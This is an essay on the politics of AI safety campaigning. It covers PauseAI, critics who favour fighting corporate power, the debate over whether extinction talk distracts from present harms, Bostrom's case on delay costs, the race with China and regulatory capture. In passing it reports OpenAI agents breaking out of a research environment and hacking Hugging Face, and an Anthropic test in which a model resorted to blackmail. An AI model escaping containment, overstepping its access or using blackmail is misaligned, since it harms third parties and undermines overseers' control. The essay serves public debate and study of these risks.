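He is more convincing when he denies that this is a contest between penniless campaigners and big tobacco. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the industry's main super PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while AI safety PACs had become a major source of election money. Advocates can evidently fight elections without organising marches. However, the article also describes an electorate that wants AI regulation, so the safety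 PACs were spending with public opinion on their side.

PauseAI replies in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal from June 2026, that campaigners have to build an organisation before a political opportunity arrives, because afterwards is too late. Leicht himself had predicted in January that a short opportunity for federal legislation would open after the midterms and close when the presidential primaries began, probably in late 2027. If he is right, advocates who waited to see whether they needed a movement have very little time left to build one.

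### Has Leicht changed his mind?

Leicht still opposes a popular movement for AI safety, but on much narrower grounds than before. In his spring 2026 response to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he agreed that an anti-AI movement "will happen either way" and objected to attaching fears of extinction to it. He no longer assumes that safety advocates can prevent the movement by declining to build it. In April he also acknowledged that introducing Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to the subject "sounds a lot like success", although he considered their bill unsound and its chances close to zero.

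He has moved further on slowing AI down. In March he argued for adjusting the present course rather than interrupting it. By the ChinaTalk interview he allowed that "a marginal, coordinated slowdown" could be good, though he still rejected an indefinite pause. In September, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, Leicht and Singer discussed what it would take. Leicht said that companies would have to agree on a standard and find a way to check compliance, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside each firm. The government would then have to put the agreement into law and extend it abroad. He added that President Trump had shown no interest and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Much of the industry was by then willing to slow down, at least in public, but it lacked politicians who felt any need to help.

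## The case for fighting corporate power rather than extinction

Some campaigners distrust an industry that offers to slow itself down. They want a mass movement against the companies' wealth and power rather than against the risk that a future AI kills everyone. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that people needn't wait for a machine that kills people, because "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her to support its view that fears of extinction are speculative.

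*The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (Austin McCoy, 2026) treats the campaigns against data centres and number-plate cameras as parts of one struggle against technology oligarchs. McCoy wants workers and communities to direct technology towards socially useful goals and away from policing, weapons and the exploitation of workers. More than 30 students from the Sunrise Movement made a similar complaint in August 2026, when they protested at OpenAI's new lobbying office near the White House. One told Common Dreams (2026) that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water.

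Senator Bernie Sanders sees AI as part of a longer history of who gains from new technology. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), his aides on the Senate HELP Committee minority staff calculate that since 1973 American productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. They warn that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. Sanders doesn't think the technology is all bad. At a press conference with the heads of four large unions, he asked how AI could improve human life and not just enrich Elon Musk "and his billionaire friends" (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*).

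Unions are more united against corporate uses of AI than against data centres. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes union leaders at a June convention speaking under a banner that read "AI should work for us". They attacked "bossware", the software that employers use to monitor staff, and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set what each customer pays. But the building trades oppose Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres, because their members would build them. An essay in The New Republic argues that an organised response from workers is conspicuously absent, and suggests that the Pope has been the loudest voice on the subject so far.

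These campaigners also like to say both that AI is overhyped and that it will take everyone's job. The claims are in some tension, though they don't quite contradict each other, because an employer who believes a sales pitch can dismiss people even if the software doesn't work as promised. But a movement that calls AI "fancy autocomplete" will be badly prepared if the software can do the work. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, concedes that the left risks losing the political argument over AI this way, and urges progressives to make their position consistent.

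### Why not put extinction first?

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decision-making, has set out the most careful objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the arithmetic that makes extinction outrank everything else. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of a hundred trillion future people. Cutting its probability by one in a million would then save a hundred million lives on average, and no campaign against biased hiring software could match that. Loi and his colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are experts' opinions, not observed frequencies, and that rights don't belong in the sum at all. They contend that as long as people reason this way, those who work on present harms will always lose the argument about priorities.

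This is a strong objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. It is weaker against PauseAI, whose case doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would mean about 80 million deaths on average, and the victims would have rights too. The doubt about probabilities still applies, but not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero.

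Loi and colleagues also suggest that people worried about extinction should care about accountability, because abuses of human rights could erode democracy, and eroded democracies might be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one caused by AI with the wrong goals. At least part of the argument seems right, since a government that can't make a company explain its hiring software probably can't stop the same company from training a dangerous model. Yet making companies answerable wouldn't by itself solve the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, and neither would giving their workers ownership of it.

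Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, start from the vagueness of the word "AI", which covers hiring filters, chatbots, weather models and imaginary superintelligences. Protesters' posters mix killer robots with statistics about water. Luccioni and LaCroix think this vagueness helps companies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful to climate scientists are mostly small predictive models, while the current building boom serves enormous language models. Someone who hears only "AI" will credit the language models with the benefits of the small ones.

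They describe the fear of AI as an inverted moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it, newspapers and officials portray a marginal group as a menace. Here the people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that make AI. The comparison helps show who is raising the alarm, but "panic" means fear out of proportion to the danger, so using the word assumes that the danger is small.

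In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix call this a corporate security failure and say that talk of "rogue" agents made it look like an unpredictable quirk. They are right that OpenAI should answer for it, but the company's responsibility does not make the agents any less dangerous.

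### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction campaigns usually claim both that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and that companies promote such talk because it flatters their product, delays regulation or favours large firms. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a sincere warning could still distract people from present harms.

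The charge of distraction spread in 2023, when an editorial in the journal Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Critics answer that attention is limited. This is a factual claim, but nobody published a large experiment on it until two years later.

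*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Some people read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content.

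Participants in the first experiment then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. The second experiment split this into how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. The third, with 4,800 people, used all three measures.

If the critics were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines instead raised AI's perceived capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and its perceived capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28. The strongest support for the critics came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and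 Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and found an increase of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

So reading a few articles about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But five headlines in one sitting are much less exposure than three years of news, and the views people gave straight afterwards may not last.

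A bigger limitation is that participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose between questioning a company about teenagers' chatbots and questioning it about superintelligence. The control group also read no headlines, so comparing it with the catastrophe group can't show what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a wrongful arrest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

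Evidence about legislators' time is patchy. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism, paid for a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI. This was real access, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park fits the critics' account better, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The government said this was because existing bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

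Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. They note that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risk. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes. Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings were widely reported, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

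One of these philosophers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not neutral. They concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator who thinks biased data is the main problem might order companies to clean it up, which would do little about a system that escapes control. Most of their examples also come from 2023 and 2024, when several governments wanted to regulate AI and could address each worry. Those worries would compete more in a legislature willing to pass only one short bill.

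### Do companies profit from the fear?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies advertise a danger so vast and remote that discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and then present themselves as the only people who can manage it. He considers this more effective than the tobacco industry's strategy of casting doubt, which the heads of several US cigarette companies agreed on in December 1953, when they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. He also points out that even the nuclear industry, unlike AI companies, always played down its catastrophes.

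Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. Executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them stopped work. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

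The sequence doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law, though it is suggestive. The Act that passed in 2024 kept its rules on AI in hiring and credit, and added duties for the developers of the largest models. The Commission's main proposal to delay the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the Commission said the delay would help European competitiveness. The moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have suited Musk for reasons unrelated to the Act, because he was a rival of OpenAI and was preparing his own company.

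For years, most of the people with the most to sell played down the fear of extinction, when they should have been the most eager to spread it if it were good for business. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Huang, whose company had gained more from the boom than almost any other, told the New Yorker the same year that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a giant technology company who had said outright that AI might end humanity, although Google's Sundar Pichai had spoken of people losing control of it.

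The warnings came mainly from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they were intermittent. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he talked instead about privacy, children's safety, disinformation and jobs, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Congress would have been the obvious place to raise extinction if the aim was to distract legislators from present harms. His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction.

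Altman's record fits a narrower form of the accusation. A new laboratory with no product needs donors and idealistic researchers, and a mission to save the world attracts both, but the same talk might frighten customers later. The warnings had returned by September 2026. The quotations that Irreplaceable collected for its walkout include Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling for slower progress on 12 September and Altman warning two days later that people could lose control of the future. Both spoke within a week of Jacob Coxon's public resignation, so on that occasion at least, the executives seem to have followed the alarm rather than started it.

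There are also reasons to doubt that warning of extinction is good advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that saying a technology could destroy civilisation signals that it is powerful and therefore worth more in the market. One headline they cite is about Anthropic warning of existential risks in a filing, but American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and investors who lose money can sue if they don't. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the investment boom is that people tried ChatGPT and were impressed. They also note that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to regulators about OpenAI agreements that allegedly stopped staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to frighten the public would have little reason to use such agreements.

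Whether safety rules favour large firms depends on the rules, as Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge. If every developer needed a licence that cost $5 million a year, OpenAI could easily pay, but a company of ten people would close. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would not affect the small company. The large companies' lobbying is also relevant, since it has included opposition to California's SB 1047, which covered only very large models. A pause would stop the leading companies from building anything better, but it would also stop anyone from overtaking them, and they could go on selling their existing models.

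None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. If Anyone Builds It points out that a motive for saying something doesn't make it false, and that researchers with nothing to sell were giving the same warning years before these companies existed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would probably make things worse. But motives do matter when the evidence is someone's word. Irreplaceable's page relies heavily on statements by the people building AI that it could kill us. Readers persuaded mainly by those statements have good reason to ask what those people stand to gain.

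### The accusation without a plot

Kayser-Bril doubts that there was ever a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and went along with it. This points to the critics' best reply, which is that even a sincere warning that distracts no one affects who gets consulted. If the danger is that engineers may lose control of a machine, the obvious people to consult are engineers, most of whom work for the companies, and the obvious remedies are more tests and more research. When the danger is framed this way, a nurse who wants to refuse an order from hospital software has no relevant expertise, and the question of who owns the software never comes up.

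Loi and colleagues also observe that worrying about extinction costs an AI company very little, because if AI stays under control the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits won't matter. A ruling that the company must pay the artists whose work it used could cost it billions. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't count against this argument, because people can care deeply about job losses even while the official committee on AI contains no trade unionists.

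As a criticism of the inside game, the argument is hard to answer. The 2023 extinction statement contained no specific demands, so its signatories could endorse it and keep training larger models. The argument is much weaker against PauseAI. The ban it wants on training the next models would threaten AI companies' investors more than most rules on bias would, and people who march to Downing Street are not leaving the matter to experts. Critics who think that any talk of extinction serves the industry have to explain why the industry would want such a ban.

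### Campaigning together

The two camps are divided partly by habit. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other ones, and the London march of February 2026 put the idea into practice. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told them "We do not agree on everything", but said they shared the conclusion that AI should slow down, as Transformer reports.

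Pull the Plug doesn't quite share even that. Its *About Us* says the group is neither against technology nor anti-AI. A citizens' assembly of the kind it wants might well vote to develop medical AI faster, or decide that extinction was too remote a risk to act on. PauseAI would then have helped create a body whose decisions it had to oppose.

By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately, and Pull The Plug's invitation to its December march didn't mention extinction. Nothing suggests they had quarrelled. Marching separately let each group keep its own demand, but it also split an already small crowd.

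American groups have gone further towards a common programme. In May 2026 forty organisations, including the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation) and the youth group Encode, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute signed afterwards. Neither side had to compromise much, because the Future of Life Institute could support workers' rights without giving up its concern about extinction, and the unions didn't have to adopt that concern.

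Sanders has done more than any letter to join the fight against corporate power with the fight against extinction. He spent years attacking billionaires over wages, and in September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Two months later Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more of the AI companies' own engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. For these politicians the warnings strengthen the case against corporate power, because a company that admits it might kill everyone and carries on gives them a strong argument for public control.

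## The case that public alarm is mistaken

Some people oppose mobilisation mainly because it might work, and they think slowing AI down would be a mistake, whoever brought it about. Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and American officials who want to build advanced AI before China does hold this view. Not all opponents of slowing down think AI is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to start the worry about superintelligence, now argues that people alive today might do better to accept a large risk of extinction than to go without superintelligence.

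### What a delay would cost

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reasons that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient considering a potentially fatal operation for severe heart disease that will kill her if untreated.

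In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy rises whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. In his later models, safety research reduces the danger each year, so waiting has a benefit, and in most of them the best choice is a delay of months or a few years. PauseAI wants to stop much earlier than Bostrom, who thinks the best time for a delay is after a company has a system ready to launch, when researchers can test it.

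About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the people alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance only if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If it would have prevented half of them, the threshold is half as high. Bostrom's basic timing model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real figure, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

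*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by ten percentage points. It rejects a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The essay also argues that a pause would achieve very little, since aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use rather than years of abstract thought. But engineers are still alive after a plane crash to study what went wrong, so the analogy suits chatbots that give bad advice much better than it suits a system that could kill everyone the first time it fails.

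In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a delay would only make them wait. The forum essay replies that AI systems that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation. This answers the objection only for people who value such a civilisation as much as a human one.

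Haggstrom also thinks a company should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and he doubts people would give it. Patients who might die during a pause haven't consented to one either. Still, the need for consent is a reason to ask the public, which people who argue for speed usually don't discuss.

### Too slow or too weak to be an emergency?

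A much lower estimate of the danger would settle the matter in favour of faster AI development. Few sceptics would now say that superintelligence is hundreds or even thousands of years away, though *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections, lists this as a frequent one. The more durable objection is that powerful AI will take a long time to change the world, even if companies build it soon.

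The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. A similar pace for AI would give governments time to regulate it sector by sector, as they did with earlier technologies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a pause would also do less harm than Andreessen fears, because businesses that need decades to absorb the AI they already have wouldn't lose much income by waiting a few years for the next model.

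Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI couldn't do without us. People mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. That would change only if machines could run the whole supply chain, and people would see each step towards this and could intervene. Richards and colleagues also compared the demand to make preventing extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

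The comparison with plants is less reassuring than it sounds, since humans need plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests. The Pascal comparison works only if the probability is tiny, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10%. That figure is one researcher's judgement, but answering it means showing that it is too high. The visible steps are a better reason for calm, but they help only if somebody can stop the process when a warning comes, and many campaigners would say they are trying to make that possible.

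Some people who march against AI are sceptical too. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses the warnings from Anthropic's staff as "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jones says there is no evidence of AI improving itself. No company has reported an AI that designs its successor without human help, but AI agents already do part of the research at the leading companies, and many employees there want tools for slowing such work.

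Sceptics have a fair complaint that some evidence of AI risk reaches the public without important context. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The researchers had deliberately closed off every legitimate option. Headlines and short videos left out that the rate was zero in normal conditions.

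In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face in an incident that nobody had staged. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. The company also said that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. This counts against the view that slow adoption will protect us, because these models could do damage without any business adopting them.

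The abilities of current AI systems remain uneven. In one test that Kahn describes, researchers hid the rules of 70 text games, each of which at least one person had solved on the first attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved only 20% of the hardest group. But a system that can't work out the rules of a game may still be able to break into a computer. This evidence rules out the claim that current systems are too weak to be dangerous at all, but it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

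### The race with China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, says that an agency to approve new models would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He told critics in August 2026 that such an agency would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

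*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before arguing against it. AGI means AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The case for racing assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate every other country, that the winner's identity matters a great deal, and that rivals are racing or soon will be.

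They illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by racing, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than these payoffs suggest, even for the winner. A government in a hurry will cut corners on safety and may lose control of what it builds. The race could also start a war, and this danger grows with the advantage the winner is expected to gain. If China believed that an American lead would mean permanent American domination, it would have a strong reason to attack before the lead became decisive.

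Suppose these risks reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country whose rival holds back should then hold back too, because holding back is worth 3 and racing only 2. If its rival races, it should still race, because racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so inspections and credible promises could change the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

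Their argument gives a reason to seek an agreement but doesn't show that Beijing would keep one. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. But labelling is a small burden compared with a halt to training. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a freeze in the United States alone, but a much weaker one to the global pause that PauseAI wants, unless such a pause is impossible to negotiate or enforce.

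### "It's coming anyway"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI and synthetic biology will be extremely hard to contain. Governments want them for power and companies for profit, while researchers want to publish first. As costs fall, more people can build the technology, and a ban would have to stop all of them. On this view, protesting outside OpenAI is pointless, because someone else will build whatever OpenAI doesn't.

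People may be able to delay a useful technology even if no society has ever permanently refused one. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would slow research, make companies disclose more, and spread power across more firms and countries. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 would gain ten years to prepare.

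For now, governments could enforce a delay by controlling the supply of the most advanced chips, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. This won't last for ever, and Bostrom warns that a pause might hold only until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce it.

Suleyman himself thinks containment has to be possible, suggests using bottlenecks such as chips to buy time, and includes popular movements among his remedies. People who cite inevitability against campaigners also have to give up the argument about lost lives, because protests that can't delay AI can't delay a cure for a billion people either.

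### Who gains from fear-driven rules?

*Regulatory capture* means shaping rules or regulators to serve the industry they are meant to govern. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

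The reasoning is that frightened voters demand that new models require approval, and large companies can bear the cost and delay more easily than start-ups. Sacks also thinks Anthropic wants protection from free models. When critics proposed treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, he replied that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). American firms such as the coding company Cursor had built products on one of those models.

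Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that many of the rules his company supports exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite plenty of regulation. Exemptions protect the typical start-up, but not someone who wants to give away a model as capable as Anthropic's. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so any rule that requires companies to be able to withdraw a dangerous system would in effect ban such releases. Sacks's charge therefore still has some merit when applied to them.

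His position had shifted by September 2026. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic", but also urged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline the companies, as the EU's strict new rules will from 9 December. Erik Hoel, who wants the public to panic, also favours legal liability.

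Liability works well for harms a company can pay for, but nobody could sue after an extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still cost more than the company is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If its model helped cause a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the victims could recover less than a tenth of their losses, and the company would have had no financial reason to guard against the rest.

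### "Manufactured" protests

Several critics say the alarm is fake. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) puts the word "protests" in quotation marks. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

Huxiu makes the fullest argument about money, saying that much of the anxiety online had "a budget and a purpose" from the start. It reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertising in key American states. It also cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who said she refused a lobbying firm's offer to pay her to warn that AI would kill everyone. She said the firm had even scripted her look of fear. But Huxiu found the same methods on the other side, where the group Build American AI paid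 creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. The use of paid messengers therefore can't discredit one side without also discrediting the other.

Donors' money can make a crowd poor evidence of what the public thinks, as Leicht fears, but it doesn't change the chance of extinction. It would affect whether the protesters are right only if it had corrupted their evidence, for example if donors had paid researchers to hide reassuring results or had scripted Coxon's warning. Even then, the July hack would still be evidence, because OpenAI acknowledged it and it had a victim outside the company.

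## Do business and political interests make AI more dangerous?

Money may also affect which AI systems companies build and which laws they have to obey. *Entrenched interests* are groups with money, political access or public office that gain from present policy and can defend it. Campaigners who blame these groups for the danger of AI might mean that the groups cause the risk, because companies racing for customers and investment release models too early and spend too little on safety. They might mean that the groups use lobbying to block laws that would make AI safer. Or they might only mean that some people are getting rich from a dangerous technology.

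Evidence that people profit from AI is easy to find, but it does little to show that their interests make AI more dangerous. Nvidia sells chips to careful and careless developers alike, and would do so even if AI were harmless. To show that interests cause the risk, campaigners need evidence that companies take chances they would avoid if they had fewer rivals or less to gain. Campaigners who claim that interests also block the remedy need an example of a rule that would have reduced the risk, and some reason to think it would have passed if nobody had lobbied against it.

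OpenAI's history offers some evidence that competition makes companies less careful. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the research team never received close to that much. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework also allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This evidence comes from one company, and nobody knows how much safer its models would have been if it had kept its promise.

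### Why a few companies can beat millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat much larger ones. Suppose a law on safety testing would cost five AI companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the law is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to stop it. A voter would gain only $10, which isn't worth an afternoon spent reading the bill, and she would get the $10 anyway if others campaigned for the law. Most people therefore leave the campaigning to others, and the law fails.

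The danger of extinction raises the stakes for everyone, but it still gives a self-interested voter little reason to campaign. Suppose a law would cut her chance of being killed by AI by one in a thousand, and she values that at $10,000. If her letter to a senator has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes, writing the letter is worth a tenth of a cent to her. She has a far better reason to write if she cares about strangers, because the same chance of giving 200 million people a benefit worth $10,000 each is worth $200,000. Olson's theory therefore suggests that few people will campaign against AI risk, and that most of those who do will act from conscience.

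In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture because it would need the companies' help to learn anything about unreleased models and would hire from the same small pool of engineers.

Business doesn't always win, though. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, because politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Once voters paid attention, politicians had to worry about them and that expertise counted for less. This is a problem for the quiet bargaining Anton Leicht proposes, because it would take place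 in the conditions where Culpepper found companies strongest.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) made the best-known attempt to measure who influences American government policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared these outcomes with the wishes of middle-income people, the wishes of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups. When they analysed all three together, the richer people and the interest groups had substantial influence, and middle-income people had almost none.

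The main criticism of the study is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually wanted the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien later found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on only 53% of those. This criticism weakens the finding about interest groups less, because their positions had almost no correlation with the average citizen's. The study may even understate business influence, since pollsters seldom ask about the obscure issues on which Culpepper would expect companies to do best.

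### Who gets heard

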